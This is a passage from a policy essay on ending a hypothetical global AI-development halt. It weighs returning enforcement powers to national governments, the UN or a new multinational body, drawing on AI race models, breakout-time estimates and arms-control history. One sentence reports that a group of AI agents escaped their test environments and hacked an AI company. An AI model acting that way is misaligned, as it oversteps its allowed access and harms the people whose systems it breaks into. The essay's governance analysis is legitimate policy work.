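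NTIA extended the contract by a year because of the delay. ICANN submitted the finished plan on 10 March 2016, after more than 26,000 working hours and 600 meetings and calls. NTIA compared it with each published condition, tested it against a standard framework for internal controls, and had corporate governance experts review it. On 9 June the agency announced that the plan had passed.

Critics in Congress feared that hostile governments or the United Nations would gain influence over the internet. In early reactions collected by ICANN (2014), one member insisted that the contract should under no circumstances pass to a government, and NTIA had already promised that it would not. Congress barred the agency from spending money to give up its role, and a 2016 bill would have extended the ban for another year, the Congressional Research Service reports. Four states sued at the last minute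 (Murphy, 2016, *Judge rules ICANN handover will happen!*). A federal court in Galveston, Texas, refused to stop the transfer, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016. *Last Formal Tie To Historic US Internet Control Is Cut* (Ermert, 2016) described this as the end of an era of direct American oversight.

A holder could copy several parts of this process. NTIA set its conditions and announced what it would never accept before it saw any plan, let others do the drafting, and kept the right to reject the result. But the process had an obvious conflict of interest, because ICANN convened the search for a successor and ended up with the government's supervisory role itself.

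However, the stakes were much lower than in a halt. NTIA gave up a clerical check that it had never used to block anything, while the holder of an enforcement system would give up the ability to shut down other countries' computers. Congress and the courts could have stopped NTIA, but a holder might be able to ignore both. ICANN had been doing the work for about sixteen years, while nobody has run a halt. Excluding governments made sense for a list of internet names, but a halt probably needs governments to search buildings and arrest people.

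NTIA could also miss its deadline safely. Its transfer took about two and a half years from the announcement to the contract's expiry. The illustrative rates used earlier put the yearly risk of collapse at 3% under the holder and 1% under a recipient. At those rates, waiting that long would add about five percentage points to the chance that the halt fails. A holder that wants a process as open as NTIA's would do better to have others draft the plan before the halt begins.

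## Returning the powers to national governments

A holder could return control of AI to the world's governments, each of which would track chips, license projects and punish violators in its own territory. Nobody would keep the holder's power to shut down computers in other countries, so the halt would last only as long as governments chose to maintain it.

### What governments already have

Governments already have courts, police, taxes and internationally recognised authority, so this option needs the fewest new institutions. Even the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which places a council above the member states, leaves most of the work to national authorities. A government can order owners to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, interview the technicians who build data centres, and search the small sites that satellites miss. It can also punish people for doing forbidden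 research. The top AI companies together employ roughly 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work, so a national security service could plausibly keep track of them.

National governments routinely use many of these powers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector on site. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law binding private companies to it. The draft leaves the search for secret projects mostly to national intelligence agencies, because giving an international body an adequate intelligence service would be unprecedented.

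But governments vary widely in competence and legitimacy. Many existing bans on AI don't assign anyone to detect breaches, and a government that tracks researchers and approves AI projects could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan carries this risk and suggest narrow mandates, transparency and shared controls. These safeguards would do little in a dictatorship, because the government there decides how transparent to be.

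The bigger doubt is whether the halt would last. Before it, these governments or the companies in their territory were racing each other, and returning the powers to them might restart the race.

### How a race makes teams less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of such a race at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It works like this:

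1. There are *n* teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. A large *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*.
3. The team with the highest score builds its AI. It succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
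4. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the equilibrium, the safety levels at which no team could do better by changing its own. In the easiest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

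If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it. The cut also adds *ε* to its risk of disaster, but this matters to the team only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1 (full safety). Below that cap, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). It rises with the number of teams because each team is then less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

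Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate. When every team knows every team's capability, the strongest always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake it by being reckless. So if its lead is narrow, it takes few precautions.

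The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

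There is some evidence that people behave roughly like this. In a laboratory race game, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. But players in an experiment aren't governments, and the model leaves out most of what governments do. Its teams meet once, know exactly how dangerous each choice is, and cannot inspect or punish one another.

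The reasoning behind racing may also be mistaken. Its supporters often treat AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this overestimates the benefits of winning and ignores that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. If that is right, a well-informed government could stay in a halt out of self-interest. But every government able to build the system has to see it that way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

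### What a halt changes

A halt can reduce the number of teams by controlling chips. If only two or three countries have enough hardware to train an advanced model, only those countries can race. A holder that gave every government its data centres back, or divided them equally to be fair, would increase the number of teams again.

Shared evidence of danger can lower enmity, which in the model measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. If leaders come to believe a disaster would kill their own citizens too, a rival's victory seems less bad. With two teams and full information, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 67% to 42%. With five teams, the risk falls from 83% to 67%, so persuading leaders of the danger helps much more when there are few teams.

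Inspections allow governments to agree on more safety than each would choose alone, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend when a race is especially dangerous. But inspectors also learn how far each country has got, and in the model this knowledge is harmful. The draft agreement requires its technical body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China. It would probably be safer for inspectors to report whether a country is keeping to the limits and to say as little as possible about how good its researchers are. However, secrecy makes it harder to build trust, as Armstrong and colleagues also note.

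Published methods and trained scientists would remain after a halt, and countries that had been behind would have had years to study those methods by the time governments regained their powers. The leading country's margin would then be small, which is when the model predicts the least caution.

Rivalry between countries would probably continue too. Anthropic wants democracies to lead in AI, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. Anyone who believes this will see a halt as a rival's trick and will hurry to leave it.

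### How quickly a government could break out

Breakout time is how long a government that abandons the halt would need to build a prohibited system. Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. Any cluster of more than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. This cluster limit helps enforce the training limits, because 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 operations but two years to reach 10^24.

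Suppose a dangerous system needs 10^25 operations, ten times the limit. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the rate used in the draft, then after four years the system will need 10^25 ÷ 3^4, or about 1.2 × 10^23.

| Years of further research | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 20 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 90 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 10 days |

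Within four years, the compute needed to train a dangerous system would fall well below the ban's threshold, and someone could train one in three months on an unmonitored cluster. At the highest rate Barnett cites, sixtyfold a year, most of that drop would happen in a single year.

This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as computation. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A quite different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

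Governments can pass laws restricting research and arrest people who break them, but it is very hard for governments to check each other's compliance. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret programme, but they acknowledge that a new approach might take only a few researchers and ordinary computers. A government could do such work inside a military laboratory and refuse entry on grounds of national security.

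The danger is more immediate if governments get large data centres back. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 operations in about twelve days, and 100,000 would do so in little more than a day. A real project would take longer because it would need trial runs. Even so, the draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself, and inspectors would then wait up to 24 hours for access. A government that expelled its monitors and started training could be halfway done before others agreed on a response.

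Scher and colleagues accept that their plan leaves breakout times short. They say breaking out might take a decade or more if countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, but the world would then lose the benefits of AI that is safe to use. These breakout times do not apply to a government that already has a copy of a dangerous model, because it can run the model straight away.

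### How governments lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett's full list of these dangers, in *The Closing Window* (August 2026), has fifteen entries, grouped into hardware failures, the erosion of training limits, the creation of dangerous models, and political obstacles. He gives no probabilities, so the list is more useful as a set of things to prevent than as a forecast.

Governments would cause several of these failures themselves. A government that expects a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, and one with chips in military data centres may refuse to let anyone count them. Even an honest government has to prove to its rivals that it has no hidden chips. By Barnett's count, eight of the other fourteen failures either lead states to refuse international verification or make a refusal more damaging.

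He also describes how support for restraint could weaken. Economies may come to depend on AI, and AI companies will lobby against limits, perhaps with the help of their own persuasive models. A plan in which the United States and China each bring in their allies would get harder if more countries stopped siding with either. A war between the United States and China would probably end any chance of cooperation.

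Some of his remedies would make it safer to return the powers to states. Governments could encourage companies to sell access to chips over the internet instead of selling the chips, so that most countries could use AI without owning the means to train it. They could also keep chip factories in a few countries and require new chips to report their location. These measures would spread the benefits widely while limiting how many states could race. They would also be unpopular, because most governments would get back much less control than the phrase "returning the powers" suggests.

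### Breakdown and secret projects

The AI Futures Project thinks the open breakdown of a deal to halt AI development is a larger and more neglected risk than secret projects, which plans for a halt tend to focus on catching. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040, while companies in many countries advance slowly and publish their research.

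One of the scenario's six authors puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the legal ones, or is about to, at around 20%. A colleague estimates a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within its first ten years. That is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of about 6.7%, which is higher than any of the illustrative rates used earlier. At that rate, the deal would have only a 25% chance of lasting twenty years. These are personal estimates about an imaginary treaty, but the authors have spent a year working through how it might fail, and they still favour it.

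The comparison may not carry over to a complete halt. The group's median estimate is that a well-run secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. In *AI 2040*, such a project has to overtake legal projects that have far more hardware and are still advancing. Under a halt, the legal projects stop advancing, so a secret project can overtake them by continuing to advance. Half a percent of today's roughly 20 million frontier chips is about 100,000, which would be enough to train a frontier model. Secret projects are therefore probably a bigger share of the danger in a halt than in a slowdown, though breakdown could still be the larger risk.

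A breakdown is especially dangerous if the world has kept building chips, because the race would then resume with far more hardware than before. The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to address this. After the deal, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend its data centres there, so if the deal collapsed each would destroy them before its rival could seize them. Both would then rely on a smaller, agreed reserve of chips that roughly preserved the balance from before the deal.

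The proposal's strength is that a government that broke the deal would lose the hardware that made breaking it attractive. It is less convincing with five powers than with two, since each new data centre would have to be within reach of several rivals without any of them being able to defend it. It also depends on Mongolia and Canada agreeing to host the sites, and on leaders destroying very expensive property during a crisis. One reader asked why the two powers shouldn't dismantle the chip supply chain instead, given how much cooperation the plan already assumes. The group replied that it wants more chips because developers can use them to run safer but less efficient kinds of AI.

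Scher and colleagues would forbid research on better general-purpose algorithms. *AI 2040* proposes slowing this research but publishing all of it, so that national regulators could see each other's evidence and agree on similar rules without a global regulator. This is an advantage if powers return to national governments, but secret projects could read the research too. One author estimates that they could use about 38% of all progress under full openness, compared with 7% if researchers worked in long-term isolation. Openness therefore looks safe only while chips are tightly controlled.

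### Three arms control agreements

The nearest historical evidence comes from governments that agreed not to build nuclear weapons or to limit the ones they had. The National Institute for Public Policy objects that counting and capping weapons is the wrong model for AI, which it regards as a general-purpose technology. The objection has force against limits on research or software, but less against limits on chips, which are physical objects made in a few factories. The nuclear cases may still be too encouraging, because AI, unlike warheads, gets easier to build by a factor of three every year.

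North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 to continue its weapons programme. It tested a bomb in 2006 and carried on despite UN Security Council sanctions. It is the only one of the treaty's 191 parties to have announced its withdrawal, which is a very good record by the usual standards of international law. A halt would need a better one, because it could fail for everyone if a single state left and built a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues therefore require a year's notice, during which a departing state must give up its large chip clusters or let others disable them. This works only if the state cooperates, and North Korea probably wouldn't have.

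Under the 2015 Iran deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN lifted most of its sanctions in return. The first Trump administration "lost faith in its validity", as Global Security Review puts it, and withdrew the United States in 2018. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear sites, and American aircraft joined the bombing nine days later. A change of government in a leading country can undo a halt agreement in the same way, even when the inspected country hasn't left. Force can then delay a programme, but it is a poor substitute for a working agreement, especially against a major power with nuclear weapons.

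According to the Quincy Institute, New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2024), and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, notes that its expiry ended the last binding arrangement for the two countries to check each other's strategic forces. The Quincy Institute attributes the wider decline of nuclear cooperation partly to competition among three great powers instead of two. This fits the race model, in which adding a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67% when enmity and *μ* are both 1 and no team knows its own or the others' capabilities.

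Arms control has also had successes. Under the first START treaty, the two sides inspected each other's nuclear sites hundreds of times in a few years, despite deep mistrust. A violation also doesn't always end a treaty. The Soviet Union built an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* records that it later corrected the violation and complied. That correction took time, and an AI halt would allow time for one only if breakout were slow.

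### When a return to states would hold

These cases and the breakout arithmetic suggest five conditions for a lasting return:

1. Few governments hold enough chips to race. The rest get access to useful AI over the internet, on terms that the chip-holding states can't easily withdraw as a political punishment.
2. Other states can disable a government's chips faster than it could train a dangerous system with them. That might mean remote switches, data centres within a rival's reach, or simply fewer chips. A promise to give notice is not enough.
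3. Research on more efficient training is slow, and outsiders can check that it is slow. Otherwise breakout times shrink until nobody can respond in time.
4. No government has its own copy of a model that is already dangerous to run.
5. Leaders of the main powers believe that a disaster would hurt them too, and that belief survives elections and successions. A halt with no expiry date would also avoid New START's fate of simply running out.

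The fourth condition is the hardest for the holder to guarantee, because nobody can yet prove that every copy of a model is gone. The third may be the hardest for governments to maintain.

Governments also can't satisfy the second and third conditions by acting separately. Each has a reason to judge its own doubtful cases leniently and its rivals' harshly, so someone else has to inspect the sites and decide whether an odd reading is an accounting error or a secret project. A durable return would give policing, licensing and punishment to national governments but keep inspection and the ability to disable chips under some form of joint control.

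## Handing the powers to the United Nations

Joint inspection requires a shared inspecting body, and the United Nations is the obvious candidate. It has 193 member states, and its Security Council can give orders that bind them all. But the UN's institutions have very different powers, so a holder would have to choose which one to hand its own powers to.

### What each part could legally do

| Part | Legal powers | Who votes | Who can block |
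|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Orders sanctions or force, and binds every member | 15 states, with nine votes needed | Any of the five permanent members |
| General Assembly | Debates, recommends, sets the UN budget | All 193 members, one vote each | A third of those voting, on important questions |
| Secretariat | Carries out instructions and warns the Council of threats | Nobody, though the Council nominates its head and the Assembly appoints | Any permanent member, by rejecting a nominee |
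| New agency | Whatever its founding resolution or treaty allows | Depends on its rules | Depends on its rules |

The Security Council could lawfully order a halt. Once it decides that something threatens international peace, it can impose sanctions and, if those are inadequate, authorise military action. It can also make general rules, as it did in 2004 when it required every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. An order to register chips and admit inspectors would be a bigger step of the same kind. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued in September 2026 that advanced AI already falls within the Council's remit because it makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to get.

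The Council has no army. Its founders expected member states to supply forces under a Military Staff Committee, but Cold War tensions had made the committee useless by 1948, according to *Research note on the UN Charter*, a short history by van der Merwe and Hadshar for Forethought. The Council has depended on willing governments for forces ever since. If a holder gave it a capable enforcement system, the Council would have its own force for the first time.

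The General Assembly has no veto, but its resolutions don't bind member states. Under a 1950 resolution called Uniting for Peace, it can recommend sanctions or military action when a veto blocks the Security Council. Each member state has one vote, so China has the same voting power as Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people.

The Secretariat is the UN's staff, under the Secretary-General. It could keep the register of chips and employ the inspectors, but it needs instructions from the Council or the Assembly and can't punish anyone.

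The Security Council or the General Assembly could create an agency by resolution. The Council could compel countries to admit inspectors, but any permanent member could veto the agency's creation. An agency created by the Assembly could inspect a country only with its permission. Alternatively, states could found the agency by treaty and then link it to the UN, as they did with the World Health Organization. The treaty could leave out the veto, but it would bind only the states that joined. Such an agency would probably still need the Council to impose serious punishments. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, reports violators to the Council and can't impose sanctions itself.

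### Why the great powers have a veto

The UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, gave vetoes to far more countries. Nearly every decision needed the agreement of all members present, so up to 15 countries could veto a decision in its Council and up to 58 in its Assembly. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2023) describes how Japan vetoed a resolution condemning its 1931 invasion of Manchuria and then left the League. The United States never joined, partly because Republican senators thought the League would take away Congress's power to declare war.

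The UN's planners wanted fewer vetoes, but the leaders of the great powers each wanted one. They disagreed about whether a country should have to abstain when the Security Council voted on that country's conduct. American, British and Chinese officials at first thought it should. The Soviet Union refused because it expected to have no friends on the Council, and the 1944 talks at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington ended without agreement on the question.

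American leaders then began to see advantages in the Soviet position. In January 1945 President Roosevelt worried that the Council might take up a quarrel between the United States and Mexico without an American vote. At Yalta in February, the two sides compromised. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but a permanent member may veto sanctions or force against itself.

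Smaller states fought the veto at the San Francisco conference that spring. Herbert Evatt of Australia suggested requiring three vetoes to defeat a motion. The great powers told the others that there would be no UN without the veto, and the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft charter in front of the delegates to make the point. A committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. The US Senate approved the Charter by 89 to 2, and President Truman later wrote that senators would have rejected any plan without the veto.

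James calls the vetoes "evitable", meaning that their number, holders and scope could have been different. France nearly declined its permanent seat, for example, and Roosevelt for a time wanted one for Brazil. But James thinks the UN could not have existed with fewer than three vetoes. Van der Merwe and Hadshar call the existence of the veto "somewhat over-determined", because Congress insisted on one and the Soviet Union would have had to get one too. Their note is based on only twenty hours of research, but it agrees with James's much more detailed account on this point.

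Both accounts suggest that the strongest states won't join a body that can use force against them without their consent. A UN that controlled an enforcement system would threaten them far more than the Security Council did in 1945, so they would probably demand a veto over that system too.

### What the veto would do to a halt

Suppose inspectors report that China is training a prohibited model in a military data centre. Fourteen members of the Security Council vote for sanctions, China votes against, and the resolution fails. The United States could also veto sanctions against itself, and either country could veto sanctions against an ally. The Council therefore can't punish any of its five permanent members, which include the two countries best placed to break out of a halt. Other governments could still impose their own sanctions, and the General Assembly could recommend them, but no state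 would have a duty to join in.

The veto could also make a halt hard to end. Repealing an order takes nine votes and no veto, so if an order has no end date, any permanent member could keep it in force indefinitely. The lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto". In August 1990 the Council imposed trade sanctions on Iraq with no expiry date, and the United States and Britain would not agree to lift them. Most lasted until May 2003, after an American-led invasion had overthrown the government.

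A dishonest permanent member could run a secret AI project, veto any penalty for it, and veto the end of the halt to keep its rivals behind.

An expiry date would stop one permanent member from prolonging the halt, but it would let any permanent member end the halt by vetoing its renewal. If the Council had to renew the halt every year, and each permanent member had an independent 2% chance of refusing, the halt would have about a 10% chance of ending each year (1 − 0.98^5) and only a 13% chance of lasting twenty years. With no expiry date, all five would have to agree to end the halt. If safe AI became possible and each had an independent 70% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only 17% of the time. These probabilities are invented, and in practice the five governments would influence one another, but requiring all five to agree makes both renewing the halt and ending it much less likely.

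Careful drafting can reduce both problems. In 1998 the Council decided to suspend its sanctions on Libya as soon as the Secretary-General reported that two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing had arrived in the Netherlands for trial. The suspension took effect in 1999 without another vote. The 2015 Iran deal used the reverse veto. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member could veto that. Britain, France and Germany triggered the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

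A resolution on AI could automatically impose penalties on any state that inspectors found in violation, including a permanent member. But all five permanent members would have to accept this in advance, and governments might still not apply the penalties, just as Russia and China refused to recognise the renewed sanctions on Iran. Automatic release would also be difficult. UN sanctions on Libya were suspended when the two Lockerbie suspects arrived in the Netherlands, which was much easier to certify than a solution to alignment would be.

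### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to give up control of a dangerous technology in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. The plan began with a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as the panel's leading scientist. In March 1946 they concluded that inspections alone would fail, because the same mines and plants could supply power stations or bombs. They proposed an international authority that would own the uranium and run the dangerous plants. Any national plant of that kind would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would not gain a decisive lead.

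Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June 1946 Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all atomic activity dangerous to world security and would license and inspect the rest. He added penalties to the plan for states that possessed a bomb, separated material for one, seized the Authority's plants, obstructed its work, or ran dangerous projects without a licence. He wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system was working.

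Acheson and Lilienthal disliked the demand about the veto. They thought it would antagonise the Soviet Union and achieve little, since a great power that seized the plants would bring the world close to war no matter how the Council voted.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse sequence. States would first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons, destroy all their stocks within three months of its taking effect, and pass laws to punish violators. They would discuss international controls separately, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. Under Baruch's sequence, the Americans would have kept their bombs while foreign inspectors learned where Soviet uranium and industry were.

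On 30 December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Van der Merwe and Hadshar attribute the plan's failure to a Soviet veto, but the Soviet Union did not formally veto it until June 1948, when a version reached the Security Council. The Commission's vote had settled little, because the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

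Historians give several reasons for the failure. Barton Bernstein concluded that neither side was willing to take the risks the other required. David Holloway, who wrote a history of the Soviet bomb, emphasises Stalin's determination to get one after Hiroshima, which suggests that better terms might not have helped. Other historians put more weight on the American terms, including the timetable and the attack on the veto, and note that the United States tested bombs at Bikini Atoll during the talks. The Soviet government also feared foreign inspectors and knew that Western countries could usually win votes in the UN.

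The holder of an enforcement system would have the same problem with timing. If it keeps its powers until the controls are working, other states have to trust it, and if it hands them over earlier, it has to trust those states. But the holder could have a much stronger bargaining position than Baruch did. The Soviet Union could refuse his offer because it was building its own bomb, whereas a state that refused the holder's terms would remain under the holder's control, since the halt would stop it from building a rival system. The holder might therefore get the permanent members to give up the veto on penalties. An agreement made under that much pressure would add little to the new arrangement's legitimacy, and governments might abandon it once the holder had given up its power.

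### Changing the Charter or starting again

Article 109 of the UN Charter allows a conference to review the whole document. Calling one takes the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council, so no state can veto it. Daley (2026), who advocates a review, stresses this in *Reinventing the United Nations*. But any amendments need ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council. The Charter has been amended before, for example to expand the Council from 11 to 15 members in 1965, but that reform did not change the vetoes.

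In 2024 the Global Governance Forum, which campaigns for UN reform, published a draft Second Charter that would get around this requirement. If a review conference broadly agreed on reforms and a permanent member was about to block them, the other states could found a new legal entity, also called the United Nations, which would take over the old one's assets and treaties. Democracy Without Borders' *How to circumvent the veto and establish a Second UN Charter* compares this to the American constitutional convention of 1787. The existing rules required all thirteen states to approve any change, so the delegates wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine had ratified it.

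The comparison with the ratification of the US Constitution is weak for a halt. Nine states could start without the other four because their government could function in the meantime, but a halt could fail while the United States or China stayed out. The draft would also treat every existing UN member as a member of the new body, although a treaty doesn't normally bind a state that hasn't accepted it. Its supporters admit that some powerful countries might "remain aloof". Daley expects reform to take decades, and the UN replaced the League of Nations only after a world war.

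A new Charter is therefore unlikely to produce a recipient before a halt begins. A review conference is more realistic, since it could at least show how many governments would accept a body without a veto. It might also be useful after a halt, when the holder of the powers could refuse to hand them over until the UN is reformed.

### The UN's position in late 2026

The UN has built two institutions for AI so far, and neither can inspect or punish anyone. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that the first Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries to Geneva in July 2026. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped establish both bodies, told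 him that the next chance to strengthen them is a review in 2027 or 2028.

The UN's interest in AI has grown much faster than its powers. In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022. The scientific panel had just described how a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In the same week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

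On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and for ways to verify that states kept their commitments. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked for shared standards and fast reporting of incidents. Their proposals, as summarised in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), would help a halt but fall far short of one.

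The American government opposed even this direction. The day before, President Trump had promised that the United States would only encourage AI and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to create a new global governance structure (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026).

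Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to a Chinese-language report by 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. France called for a global mechanism, and Britain wanted one set of global standards. China says it wants to work through the UN on AI governance (China Daily, 2026), though that is easier to say while the United States is blocking anything binding. Today, the United States would probably veto a resolution to give the UN enforcement powers, and Russia might too.

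The Council also can't agree on who should run the Secretariat. António Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, and by 4 December the Council had held ten straw polls (informal secret votes) without choosing a successor. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the latest with 11 votes in favour and 4 against, but two of the votes against came from permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council fails to agree (Massoud, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*, 2026). Diplomats speculate that a current under-secretary-general could act as caretaker. An enforcement system would need a clear rule, because its inspectors and key-holders can't wait months to learn who is in charge.

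### How the UN does on the four tests

The UN does best on legitimacy. Nearly every rights-respecting democracy is a member and continues to consent, which meets the first part of Buchanan and Keohane's standard. The UN's public debates also let outsiders challenge its reasons, and the General Assembly gives a voice to countries that would have no seat in a deal between the United States and China. The Security Council has a weaker claim to legitimacy, since its permanent seats reflect the alliances of 1945, and James quotes research that traces much of its inaction on mass atrocities to the veto. The Council probably meets a modest minimum standard, but mainly because no existing institution is better.

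The UN lacks the skills and resources to use these powers today. It has no staff to track chips or inspect data centres, and American funding cuts have badly strained its budget. But UN inspectors destroyed much of Iraq's chemical arsenal in the 1990s, so a new agency could learn the work if it had money, technical staff and the Security Council's backing.

Taiwan is a more awkward problem because inspectors would need access to TSMC's chip factories there, but Taiwan has had no UN seat since the People's Republic took over China's membership in 1971. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwanese nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States, so a workaround is possible. An arrangement for chip factories would be far more contentious because their output matters so much to both the United States and China.

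If the Security Council controls a powerful AI, the veto gives valuable protection against capture, because no single state can turn the Council against another permanent member. But the veto also lets each of the five permanent members exempt itself from the rules and block a Secretary-General it dislikes, and all five together could use the AI against everyone else. Giving the AI to the Secretariat wouldn't remove this influence, because the five would still control who leads the Secretariat.

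Whether the UN passes the persistence test depends on which state breaks the halt. The UN has lasted for 81 years, and a standing order from the Security Council would be very hard to repeal, so it could hold small and middling states to a halt for decades. It could hold the United States or China to one only while they were willing to comply, which is too weak to pass the test. The UN would become an acceptable recipient only if the permanent members accepted automatic penalties beforehand and other states could disable a violator's chips without a further vote.

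## Creating a new multinational body

The founders of a new body can write its voting rules, so they needn't copy the Security Council's vetoes. But they need the strongest states to join, and those states will want similar protection. Three detailed proposals handle this differently.

Scher and colleagues designed a multinational body in November 2025 to halt AI development. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, a Consortium of governments runs the slowdown. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that ran the first global system of communications satellites. MacAskill's project is meant to build AGI, so it would need changes before it could run a halt.

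| | MIRI's coalition | The Consortium | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | As many states as possible, led by the US and China | The US and China, then other states with little say | Nine founding democracies, and any country or large company that buys in |
| Votes | The US and China decide together at first | A majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power | In proportion to investment, with 52% for the US |
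| Powers | Limits on training and research, chip tracking, sanctions and, at the extreme, force | Joint control of new chips, audits, a shared ceiling on AI capabilities | Control over all frontier training, and a ban on AI trade with countries that defy it |
| Length | Until superintelligence can be built safely, perhaps decades | About ten years | Interim, with new terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner |

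### How the United States and China would settle disagreements

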